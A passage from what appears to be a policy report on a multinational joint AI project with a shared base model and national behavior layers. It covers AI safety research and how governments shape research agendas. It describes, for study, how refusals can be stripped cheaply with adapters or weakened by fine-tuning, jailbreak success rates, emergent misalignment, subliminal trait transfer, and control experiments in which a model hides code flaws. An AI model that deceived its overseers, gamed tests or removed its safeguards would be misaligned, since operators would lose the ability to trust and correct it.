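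The red lines and the *Singapore Consensus* leave out the questions that would divide the members most. Neither contains a rule on political speech or an order of priority among principals. The Beijing statement requires "human approval" before an AI improves itself, and a project with nine governments would need to specify who can give that approval.

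## Could members share one base model and set behavior separately?

Members that agree on safety and little else could still share the most expensive part of the work, training the base model. They would add a few common rules and let each government decide the rest for its own territory without the others' consent. The AI could then write a leaflet for a political party in a country where the party is legal and decline in one where courts have banned it.

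### Three layers

The members would first pool data and computers to train a general base model. They would then post-train it on a safety core that applied everywhere. The core could set a minimal safety target through training examples in which the AI refuses to help anyone make nerve gas and lets its operators shut it down. Each government would then add a behavior layer for its own jurisdiction, or hire a company to do so. Germany's layer could cover banned parties, and an American one could meet the purchasing rules for federal agencies. Someone would have to test every finished version again, because later training can weaken what earlier training taught.

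The members would also have to decide who holds the weights. If each member receives a copy, it can add any layer it likes without asking its partners. If the project keeps the weights and runs every version itself, members can only submit training examples and instructions, and the project can reject them. The common core would then be much harder to remove, but each member would depend on whoever ran the computers.

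### Four ways to build a layer

| Method | Cost | How deeply it changes conduct | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training of all the weights | High, with weeks or months of work | Deeply, sometimes including conduct that nobody meant to change | Reload the earlier weights and lose everything learned since |
| A small add-on adapter | Low, often hours or days on a few chips | Fairly deeply | Remove one file |
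| Standing instructions | Almost nothing | Less deeply, and users can sometimes talk the model out of them | Edit the text |
| Filters | A second program that runs with every request | Not at all, since the model underneath stays the same | Switch them off |

Thomson, a model for lawyers, tax advisers and journalists, gives an idea of what further training costs. Its developers started from an open 397-billion-parameter model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026) puts the cost of the final training run at under $450,000 and of the whole effort at about $40 million, most of it for research and engineering that the developers can reuse. Even the larger figure is a small fraction of MacAskill's estimate for a single frontier training run.

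An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction to them. One block of weights might be a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or nearly 17 million. The most common method, called LoRA, builds the correction by multiplying two thin tables, say 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Together these hold about 66,000 numbers, 0.4 percent as many as the full table. When Microsoft researchers introduced the method in 2021, it cut the file for a customized GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A joint project could keep one such file per country and load the right one for each request.

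A change to the standing instructions can have unexpected results. In May 2025, someone at xAI changed Grok's instructions without authorization, and the chatbot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI reversed the change and began publishing the instructions.

In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), filters trained on a written list of rules cut the success rate of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, and added about 24 percent to the cost of running the model. But a filter works only where someone runs it. DeepSeek's app sometimes replaced a half-written answer on a sensitive topic with a refusal. People who ran the downloaded model on their own computers avoided that filter, but not the behavior the company had trained into the model.

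### Who is trying this?

Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Airbus for AI* that countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Switzerland combine their national AI efforts in one company. Members would share the general training, and national "flag carriers" would own and deploy their own post-trained models, much as Iberia and Japan Airlines operate aircraft that someone else built. The proposal recommends starting with four laboratories rather than twenty. The airline comparison is imperfect, because an airline can't easily change how its aircraft fly, whereas a flag carrier could retrain its AI. A common safety core would probably need something like an aircraft's certificate of airworthiness.

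Project Tapestry has begun to build such a system. The AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition of more than 200 organizations, launched it in April 2026. Participants receive a central base model, continue training it on their own data, and own the versions they make (AI Alliance, June 2026). The clearest national example is Vietnam, where the National Innovation Center and the technology company FPT aim to build an AI that fits Vietnamese culture and that Vietnamese institutions own and govern. BharatGen leads India's part. Its director, Ganesh Ramakrishnan, told Shaastra that a country must control its data, its training process, and "the values embedded in post-training".

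The project is still small. In its first test, four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained shared models by exchanging weights instead of data, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026). When the sites merged their weights half as often, the result was about a third worse. The organizers hoped to have a small base model of their own by the end of 2026. They will attempt a frontier-scale model in the summer of 2027 or later, if they can find enough computers, data and money.

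Tapestry also lacks the middle layer. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) lists safety work among the tasks participants can do locally and describes no rules that every version must follow.

Switzerland built both a base model and a behavior layer by itself. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, an open model with up to 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages. For controversial questions, they wrote a Swiss AI Charter, which draws on national traditions such as neutrality and consensus, and graded answers against it during post-training. They also released the base model and details of its training data, so another country could inspect the base model and add its own charter.

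OpenAI, which adapts its products for governments, comes closer to a common core with layers on top. Its Model Spec allows localization to override only "guidelines", which are defaults that context can change, except where the law requires more. The company also rules out some uses everywhere, including persecution, mass surveillance and help with weapons of mass destruction. But the legal exception could be very large, because governments that ban political parties or insults to the king usually do so by law.

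### Can a layer override what the base model learned?

A shared base model has tendencies before any government customizes its behavior. Developers have tried to remove such tendencies from Chinese models. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 prompts about them, and trained the model to answer factually. It reported that the model now answered these questions and was as good at mathematics as before.

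In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager and colleagues tested R1 1776 for leftover censorship. A 70-billion-parameter version answered freely, but a compressed copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory, again refused some questions and gave answers that followed the Chinese government's line. Perplexity's training seems to have suppressed the censorship without removing it.

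The Thomson developers used a more elaborate method. They wanted Alibaba's Qwen models to follow the Public AI Constitution, a behavior specification that the public can help to write and that anyone may modify. Chen and colleagues began with two sets of prompts, one that brought out the unwanted behavior and one that did not. They recorded the model's internal activity just before each answer and subtracted the averages:

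direction = average activity on sensitive prompts − average activity on neutral prompts

They then edited the weights to remove much of this pattern from the model's activity, choosing the spot where this would disturb other behavior least. For the same reduction in unwanted answers, their edit caused 51 to 80 percent less change elsewhere than the standard edit. Finally, they trained the model on pairs of answers in which the better one reflected the constitution.

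Both the small and the large model gained roughly 75 points on a 100-point test of disputed geopolitical topics, while their general ability scores changed by at most one point. AI judges graded the geopolitical test, so the score partly reflects the judges' biases. In the same evaluation, the models' refusals of unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 percentage points.

The large model's results were less reassuring on a harder test, in which testers tried to provoke unsafe behavior. Its score fell from 95.9 to 78.8 after the realignment, then recovered to 93.4 after later training, which included safety examples. The small model's score hardly changed. A joint project should probably expect political layers to damage the safety core sometimes, even when developers try to protect it, and should budget for repairs.

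*Project Greenhouse* (2026) does not count Thomson as fully sovereign, because details of Qwen's earlier training are unavailable. Members of a joint project could avoid that problem by training the base model themselves. They would still have to agree on the training data, and Waight's experiment with Chinese state media suggests that data alone can change how a model describes a government.

Adding values to a model may be harder than removing a refusal. A contributor to Tapestry, jneums (2026), tested this in *Cultural-CPT validation harness + Egypt/Arabic pilot*. He trained one copy of a small Qwen model on Arabic Wikipedia articles about subjects such as law, religion and family, and another copy on Arabic articles about subjects such as weather and sport. Both then answered ten questions modeled on the World Values Survey, which places countries on a map according to people's values.

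The copy with the articles on law and religion ended up 0.051 closer to Egypt than the other copy did, on a map where Egypt and Sweden are about 2.1 apart. It moved 0.039 from the original model, short of the 0.05 that jneums had set in advance as a pass. The effect appeared only in the base model. In the version that Alibaba had already post-trained, it disappeared when he varied the sample of articles. According to Tapestry's summary, its cultural tuning changed survey answers without significantly changing behavior in open-ended use. A ministry that tested its layer with a questionnaire might therefore think the layer had worked even though users noticed no difference.

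This experiment used very little training text, so a government with a national library's worth of data might do better. The result also gives members a reason to add cultural material before the common core rather than after it. But the project would then have to train the core separately into every country's version.

### Does narrow training stay narrow?

A government that trains a shared base model to change one behavior may change others too. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a set of unrelated questions, the model then gave disturbing answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class, so the apparent intent seems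 to have mattered more than the code.

Adapters don't prevent this. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect by training an adapter of the smallest possible rank on bad medical advice. Repairing the damage can take little data, at least when developers know about it. OpenAI restored a model's normal behavior with a few hundred harmless examples in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

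These experiments used plainly harmful training examples, unlike a clause about flags or kings. But there is weak evidence that the effects of political training can also spread. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to write software. The code had serious flaws in 19 percent of cases under neutral conditions, and in 27.2 percent when the request said the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that training on political rules might have taught the model to associate words like "Tibet" with something bad, but it couldn't prove this. If it is right, a layer meant to change only what the model says could also affect the safety of the code it writes for a factory.

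Even training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a popular collection of harmless instructions, and the share of harmful requests that it fully answered rose from about 6 percent to about 32 percent. A member that trained its copy only on tax law could therefore accidentally weaken the refusals in the common core.

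### Would one member's values reach the others?

*Project Tapestry* (2026), an early description of the project, says that participants' choices about values "never leak into the shared global base". That would be easy to guarantee if weights only went from the base model to the national versions, but participants can also send back what their models learned, as changes to the weights, and the project merges these into the next base model. Its engineers plan to review each contribution and make it reversible.

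Reviewers can test whether an update improves a model's Vietnamese, but they can't tell from the weight changes which opinions the update also introduced. jneums also wrote software to measure whether several cultures would remain distinct after repeated merging or drift toward the average. The early runs used only a toy model with placeholder text. Until someone runs such a test on a real model, a joint project would be safer accepting data that all members can inspect rather than weight changes from national versions.

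Values also pass between languages within one model. Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained a small multilingual model to avoid toxic text, using only English examples. Its average share of toxic continuations across 17 languages fell from 46.8 to 3.9 percent. This would make a common core easier to train, because the project wouldn't need examples in every language. But Poppi and colleagues found the same year that harmful training in one language can weaken refusals in others. A layer written for German speakers would probably affect a Turkish speaker in Berlin too, so testers would have to check each version in many languages.

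### Could a member strip out the common core?

Members who hold the weights can almost certainly set behavior separately. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used adapters to remove nearly all refusals from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with one graphics processor and less than $200. A government could do the same without telling its partners, who might find out only after someone had misused the model.

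The project could make the core harder to remove by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the general training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' other abilities, and they resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such text. But they could still use dangerous information in a prompt, and a state with its own virologists could supply it. Filtering also can't protect the rest of the core, because acceptance of shutdown is a habit rather than a piece of knowledge.

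Central hosting is a more complete answer. The project could test each adapter before loading it, reject any that weakened the safety core, and watch for misuse. But the host could cut members off from the model, as an American order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June 2026. Members would have to choose between that risk and the risk of a partner removing the safety core. They could place data centers in several countries under joint guard, though this would cost more and each site would need protection against theft by its own government.

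### A layer built for repression

A member could also keep the common core intact and use its own layer against its citizens. A shared ban on nerve gas would not stop an interior ministry from training the AI to rank people by how likely they are to organize a protest, and the other members would have paid for most of that model. Vietnam, for example, punishes propaganda against the state with up to 20 years in prison. The Tapestry announcements cover culture, customs and industry, but not this law. But the methods used to teach a model to respect Vietnamese customs could also be used to teach it to report critics.

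Supporters of the layered design can reply that repressive governments don't need a joint project to get AI. In February 2025 OpenAI described accounts, probably from China, that had used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring protests in the West. The tool seemed to run on Meta's freely available Llama. On this view, a joint AI would give such governments only the advantage of the best model over a free one. That is a fair point about a chatbot, but the joint project would be meant to make that advantage large.

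The members could instead extend the core to forbid mass surveillance and political persecution, as OpenAI's rules do. UNESCO's members have already endorsed wording against mass surveillance, so agreement may be possible. But the core would then cover more than safety, and the members would have to settle in advance some of the disputes that the layers were supposed to avoid.

Publication would be a weaker remedy that more governments might accept. Each member would have to publish its standing instructions and the rules behind its training, and the AI would tell users when a national rule had blocked an answer. A dissident would at least know what the AI was withholding. Partner governments would know too, which could matter because under international law a state that knowingly helps another commit an unlawful act can be held responsible.

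### How much autonomy is too much?

Separate layers depend on being able to tell which country an action belongs to. That becomes harder as the AI does more by itself.

| What the AI does | Whose layer applies | Does the design work? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a question or drafts a text | The user's country | Mostly, though people can send the text abroad |
| Works on the user's own systems | The user's country | Yes, if it asks a person before dealing with anyone outside |
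| Deals with people and computers in several countries for hours | Several, possibly in conflict | Only with common rules on the disputed subjects |
| Helps to train the next base model | The layer of whichever version does the work | No |

Suppose a user asks the AI to have 5,000 leaflets printed for a political party that is legal in her country. The AI compares prices and picks a printer across the border, where the party is banned. The printer handles orders with the same base model but a different behavior layer, which recognizes the party and gives the user's name to the police there. Each version followed its own country's rules, but the user was reported to a country she never chose to deal with, for something that is legal in her own.

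The members could prevent this with a common rule, such as one that lets an AI decline a foreign order but not report the customer. They would then be negotiating a shared clause about banned parties after all. Alternatively, the AI could stop and ask its user before any step that involved another country. This would preserve the separate layers but make the AI slower, and many users would approve the requests without reading them. Waiting for approval would also take too long in an emergency such as the attack on Canada's power grid.

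The design therefore seems workable for chatbots and for agents that a person supervises closely. It stops working roughly when agents start deciding for themselves whom to deal with abroad. Companies already sell agents that work alone for hours, so a joint project might reach that point before its members finish their first set of layers.

AI that helps to develop its successor poses a different problem, because its habits could enter the shared base model. Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated one way this could happen in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers. The second copy named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before the training, although the numbers never mentioned animals. The preference did not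 pass between models built on different bases. In a layered project, every national version would have the same base, which is the condition under which the effect occurred. If one country's version wrote training data for another's, or for the next joint model, reviewers could read every line and still miss the preferences it would pass on. The project could reduce this risk by having an unrelated model write the data, but members would have to trust whoever had trained that model.

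## Would value disputes stall or skew alignment research?

A joint AI with a separate behavior layer for each country would need research that nobody has finished, such as a reliable way to stop political training from weakening the ban on helping with nerve gas. Disputes between the members could stall this research or skew it, leading researchers to study different questions or soften their answers. Skew is harder to notice than a missed deadline because the laboratories stay busy and don't report which experiments they decided not to run.

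Governments have never shared an alignment laboratory, and two related efforts are only loose analogies. Governments have jointly overseen reviews of climate science for decades, but those reviews summarize other people's research. Several governments have also set up institutes that test AI models, but changes to those institutes have come mostly from one government's change of policy, not from disputes between partners.

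### Six failed attempts to set a date

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has 195 member governments, which decide by consensus what its reports cover and when they appear. Volunteer scientists write the reports. Since early 2024, the governments have been trying to set publication dates for the next three main reports, a decision that delegates expected to take minutes, according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026). Their sixth attempt, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, ended when the chair suspended the meeting, as Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) reports. The delegates also left without approving a 2027 budget. They planned to try again online in early December, according to Bianet's *Holding climate science hostage* (2026), an opinion article by a longtime participant.

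The dates matter because governments will assess their progress under the Paris Agreement in November 2028. More than 30 countries, including European and small island states, want the latest science before then. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and five others wanted two of the three reports to appear in 2029. Critics accuse such governments of making sure the evidence arrives too late. The governments reply that scientists from poorer countries need more time to take part. Kenya's representative, herself a climate scientist, makes the same argument, so it isn't only a pretext.

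The scientists kept working during the dispute. At a meeting in China in early 2025, the governments let them proceed without a deadline, according to Dawn's *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing*. So far, the dispute has held up publication dates and money more than research, though the panel's fund could run out by 2028, according to the Bianet article.

A similar delay would do more damage in a joint AI project. The climate changes little in a year, but in that time the project may replace the model that a safety report describes. A government that wanted an early release could also skew the decision by asking for a longer review, so that even an accurate safety report appeared only after the members had voted on the release.

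### Which research needs a specification?

Much of the work on keeping an AI under control doesn't depend on what the AI should ultimately value. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt and colleagues assumed that a capable model might be working against its developers and looked for ways to use it safely anyway. They had GPT-4 write programs and sometimes try to hide a flaw that an attacker could exploit. A weaker, trusted model scored how suspicious each program looked, so that a few trusted reviewers could concentrate on the most suspicious ones. A Chinese engineer and a Dutch one would only need to agree that hidden flaws are bad to run this experiment together.

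Researchers can also develop training methods with a provisional target. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues at Peking University trained one model to score how helpful an answer was and another to score how harmful it was. They then trained a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a limit. A joint project could refine such a method using a draft definition of harm, then have raters label new examples once the governments agreed on a final definition.

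The table sorts the main kinds of research by whether they could start before the members had agreed. No such project exists, so the sorting is a matter of judgment.

| Research | Would it have to wait? |
|---|---|
| Protecting the weights from theft | No |
| Monitoring an AI that may be working against its operators | No, though the members must say who the operators are |
| Methods for finding hidden goals | No |
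| Testing whether the AI can help make bioweapons | No, though deciding whom it may help would |
| Teaching a model to follow a long document | It could start with a draft |
| Studying whether political training damages safety rules | It could start with the clauses that members are likely to demand |
| Writing the raters' instructions and doing the final post-training | Yes |
| Testing whether the finished AI follows its specification | Yes |

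Value disputes would delay the research done just before release, when there is the least time to spare. Suppose the project has set a launch date and reserved six months for final training and tests. If the governments spend four of those months arguing, only two remain for that work. Basic research wouldn't be delayed, but the AI would reach users with less testing.

### Did the safety institutes change their work or only their names?

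In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) changed its instructions to scientists working with its AI Safety Institute. It removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias", according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a repost of a WIRED article. NIST also dropped a request for tools to label AI-generated content and trace where content comes from. The edits to the skills list may have changed only the vocabulary, but dropping the request for tools changed what work the government asked for.

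That June the US government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests when evaluators used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. The center also counted how often the models repeated what it regarded as misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. This is fairly good evidence that officials will add political tests to a safety evaluation, especially of a rival's model, though in this case the political test didn't replace the security tests.

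Political tests need not take much money away from other research. Under China's standard, testers check at least 1,600 answers before a launch, including those to questions about refusals. If nine members each required a test that size every month, and one person could grade 200 answers a day, the project would need about four full-time graders. A failed test would cost more, because engineers would have to retrain the model and repeat the safety tests. The best engineers might spend much of their time fixing rude answers, since a minister is more likely to complain about those than about an obscure sign of deception.

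The US institute also had a consortium of outside companies and universities, and NIST dropped the word "safety" from its name in 2026. NIST says much of the consortium's earlier work will continue, with more attention to measurement, standards, investment and adoption. FedScoop describes the new scope as part of a trend away from safety. The consortium's groups include ones on evaluation methods, bias, and chemical and biological security, according to the American standards association (ANSI, 2026). NIST describes the last of these as a restart, so that group had presumably stopped meeting. If so, a reorganization interrupted work on a danger that almost every government recognizes.

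In Britain, at least, the AI institute gave up politically sensitive subjects but kept working on loss of control. When it dropped "Safety" from its name, it stopped working on bias and on disinformation spread with AI, according to Fortune (2025). In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making advanced AI reliable and controllable.

The international network of these institutes also dropped "safety" from its name. Nine countries and the European Commission launched it in November 2024 to "advance AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with a focus on developing testing methods (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*, 2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices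 on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed commitment to a focus the members already shared.

The network's work seems to have narrowed rather than stopped. Early on, its members ran a pilot test with software from Britain and Singapore (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). After the change, they met in Seoul and continued to write guidance on good testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

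Narrowing joint work to measurement could still have a drawback. Officials can easily compare two models' scores on a set of questions, but a deceptive model might score well because it recognizes the test. The network's announcements don't show that its members cut research on deception, but a joint project would have the same incentive to prefer work whose results are easy to compare.

### What governments cut from climate summaries

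Each IPCC report has long chapters and a short summary for policymakers. Governments accept the chapters without discussing them line by line, according to the IPCC (2024), but they must approve every line of the summary by consensus. According to De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, the report's authors sit on a podium while delegates propose changes. If the delegates can't agree, they move to a smaller meeting, which can last for days. They can record a disagreement in a footnote or the minutes, or delete the sentence.

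*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares the drafts of eight summaries with the approved texts. All eight grew, by 17 to 53 percent. Of the 886 changes the researchers traced in one summary, its scientific authors had made 598 before the approval meeting, mostly to make the text clearer, more rigorous or better explained. On this evidence, government review usually adds detail. However, one of the researchers had helped lead the work on that summary, so the team wasn't entirely neutral.

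The cuts came where blame or money was at stake. The 2014 summary on reducing emissions lost three figures that grouped countries by region or income, and its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. *Government influence in information production in international organizations* (2025) likewise found that governments comment most on passages that could affect them at home.

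In a joint AI project, the equivalent of those three figures might be a chart of how often each country's behavior layer weakened the AI's ban on helping with nerve gas. The members could accept the general finding that political training sometimes damages safety rules but delete the chart, even though engineers would need it to see whose training had caused the problem and fix it.

Leaving a sentence out of a scientific summary can also affect later decisions. *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* (Hai, 2025) recounts how fossil-fuel producers had references to phasing out fossil fuels removed from a recent summary. In December 2023 the United Arab Emirates, which was presiding over the UN climate talks, claimed there was "no science" behind the demand for a phase-out. If a joint project's summary left out evidence of deception, a minister could later say the scientists had found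 none.

Governments can also influence a report before anyone writes it, because they approve its outline. De Pryck reports that oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the term "fossil fuel" at this stage. Diána Ürge-Vorsatz, a vice-chair of the panel, complained in 2025 that delegates had questioned, replaced or deleted "fossil fuel" and "Paris Agreement" in working documents (Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025)). Authors may then censor themselves to avoid a dispute. In an AI laboratory, a researcher might suspect that training a model on one member's political rules makes the code it writes less secure, as CrowdStrike suggested about DeepSeek. If she expected that member to block the study, she might choose another subject.

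Scientists can resist political pressure. When delegates came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice in 2014, the authors threatened to resign, and the delegates found a compromise. In 2025 governments could not agree on a summary of the UN's Global Environment Outlook, partly because the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The scientists refused to weaken their findings and published the report without a summary, according to *EXPOSED*, by the campaign group Power Shift Africa. Researchers in a joint AI project could also threaten to resign, but they might not be free to publish, since their results could be secret and would belong to the governments.

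Hai's analysis also suggests that members who disagree about values may still weaken research together. He compared governments' positions on individual statements and found that large polluters with opposed politics agreed more often when the science was uncertain, since emphasizing the doubt suited all of them. When the science was firm, they argued about who was to blame. He calls this result suggestive, but alignment research is much less certain than climate science, and the members of a joint project might all want to release their AI soon. They could argue for months about banned parties and still quickly agree to call a warning about loss of control "preliminary".

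### Advice without approval

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio leads the experts who write it. The European Union, the United Nations and about 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts. The writers decide on the content, so a government can argue against a paragraph but can't have it deleted.

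The climate panel's defenders would object that a government that has only given advice can ignore the result, while one that has approved every line can't easily dispute the science in later negotiations. But approval doesn't guarantee support. According to De Pryck, the United States approved a 2018 summary on 1.5°C of warming, then had the minutes record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings.

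A joint project could use both procedures. Its researchers could send their full results to every member on a fixed date, without needing anyone's approval, and the governments could negotiate only over a public summary. If they failed to agree, as governments did over the Global Environment Outlook, the members would still have the results before voting on a release.

### What would members keep to themselves?

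Even with good publishing rules, members might reserve some subjects for their own institutes. Bucknall and colleagues identify four reasons a government might hesitate to work on AI safety with a rival. The research might make AI more capable in general; post-training on raters' judgments, for instance, makes models more useful as well as safer. It might also help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to plant a hidden flaw.

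Rival states could probably most easily share methods of verification, such as checking how much computing power a training run used, and common protocols, such as a definition of an AI incident. Computers and evaluations are harder to share. A useful test of whether an AI could attack a power grid may require details of a real grid, which few governments would show to a rival. This assessment comes from an analysis of likely risks rather than a study of what governments have done, and partners in a joint project would presumably trust one another more than rivals do. Still, if the lead state kept the tests for cyberattacks and bioweapons to itself, the others would have to take its word that the AI was safe.

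Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could avoid this problem by testing for false or biased content, which reveals no military secrets. But governments with different political values would agree least on those tests. A Chinese official and an American one could easily share the questions and then disagree about which answers were false. That would leave joint work on subjects that are neither secret nor political, including methods for checking that tests are reliable and ways to monitor an AI in use.

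Researchers have so far been more willing than governments to cooperate. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. These figures count collaborations, so they don't show whether American and Chinese researchers prefer different subjects.

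### Could distrust help?

Governments sometimes pay for research because they distrust one another. In the early 1960s the United States wanted to detect underground Soviet nuclear tests, so it funded a worldwide network of about 120 seismic stations. The network also produced much of the data that supported the theory of plate tectonics. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site, which helped the two governments agree on how to verify a limit on such tests.

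A joint AI project could create a similar demand for interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behavior. A company that trusts its own engineers may see little urgency in checking its model for loyalty to the company. A Dutch government that relied on a model trained mostly in the United States would have more reason to pay for such a search. The same methods might also reveal a deceptive goal that nobody planted. The comparison with nuclear tests is imperfect because nobody yet knows how to recognize every hidden goal, whereas physicists knew what an explosion looked like.

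A country that makes progress on alignment may even share it with a rival. Bucknall and colleagues note that in the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design of its electronic locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, because an unauthorized Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Some alignment methods would be similarly safe to share, but others would also help a rival build a more capable AI.

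Disagreement about values could also increase funding for research on how an AI should handle it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) proposes that a model could present the range of reasonable views, let users steer it toward a particular view, or give different answers in the same proportions as a population would. The paper also presents evidence that ordinary post-training makes models worse at the last of these. A project whose members all wanted the same answers would have little reason to study this, but one with nine governments would need the results for its first draft. The researchers still couldn't settle which views count as reasonable.

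Distrust would help less if it also led members to restrict access. A lead state that feared theft might only let its partners ask the model questions, which is the same access that the team that failed to find the concealed goal had. A hidden loyalty would then be hardest to find for the members with the most reason to look for it.
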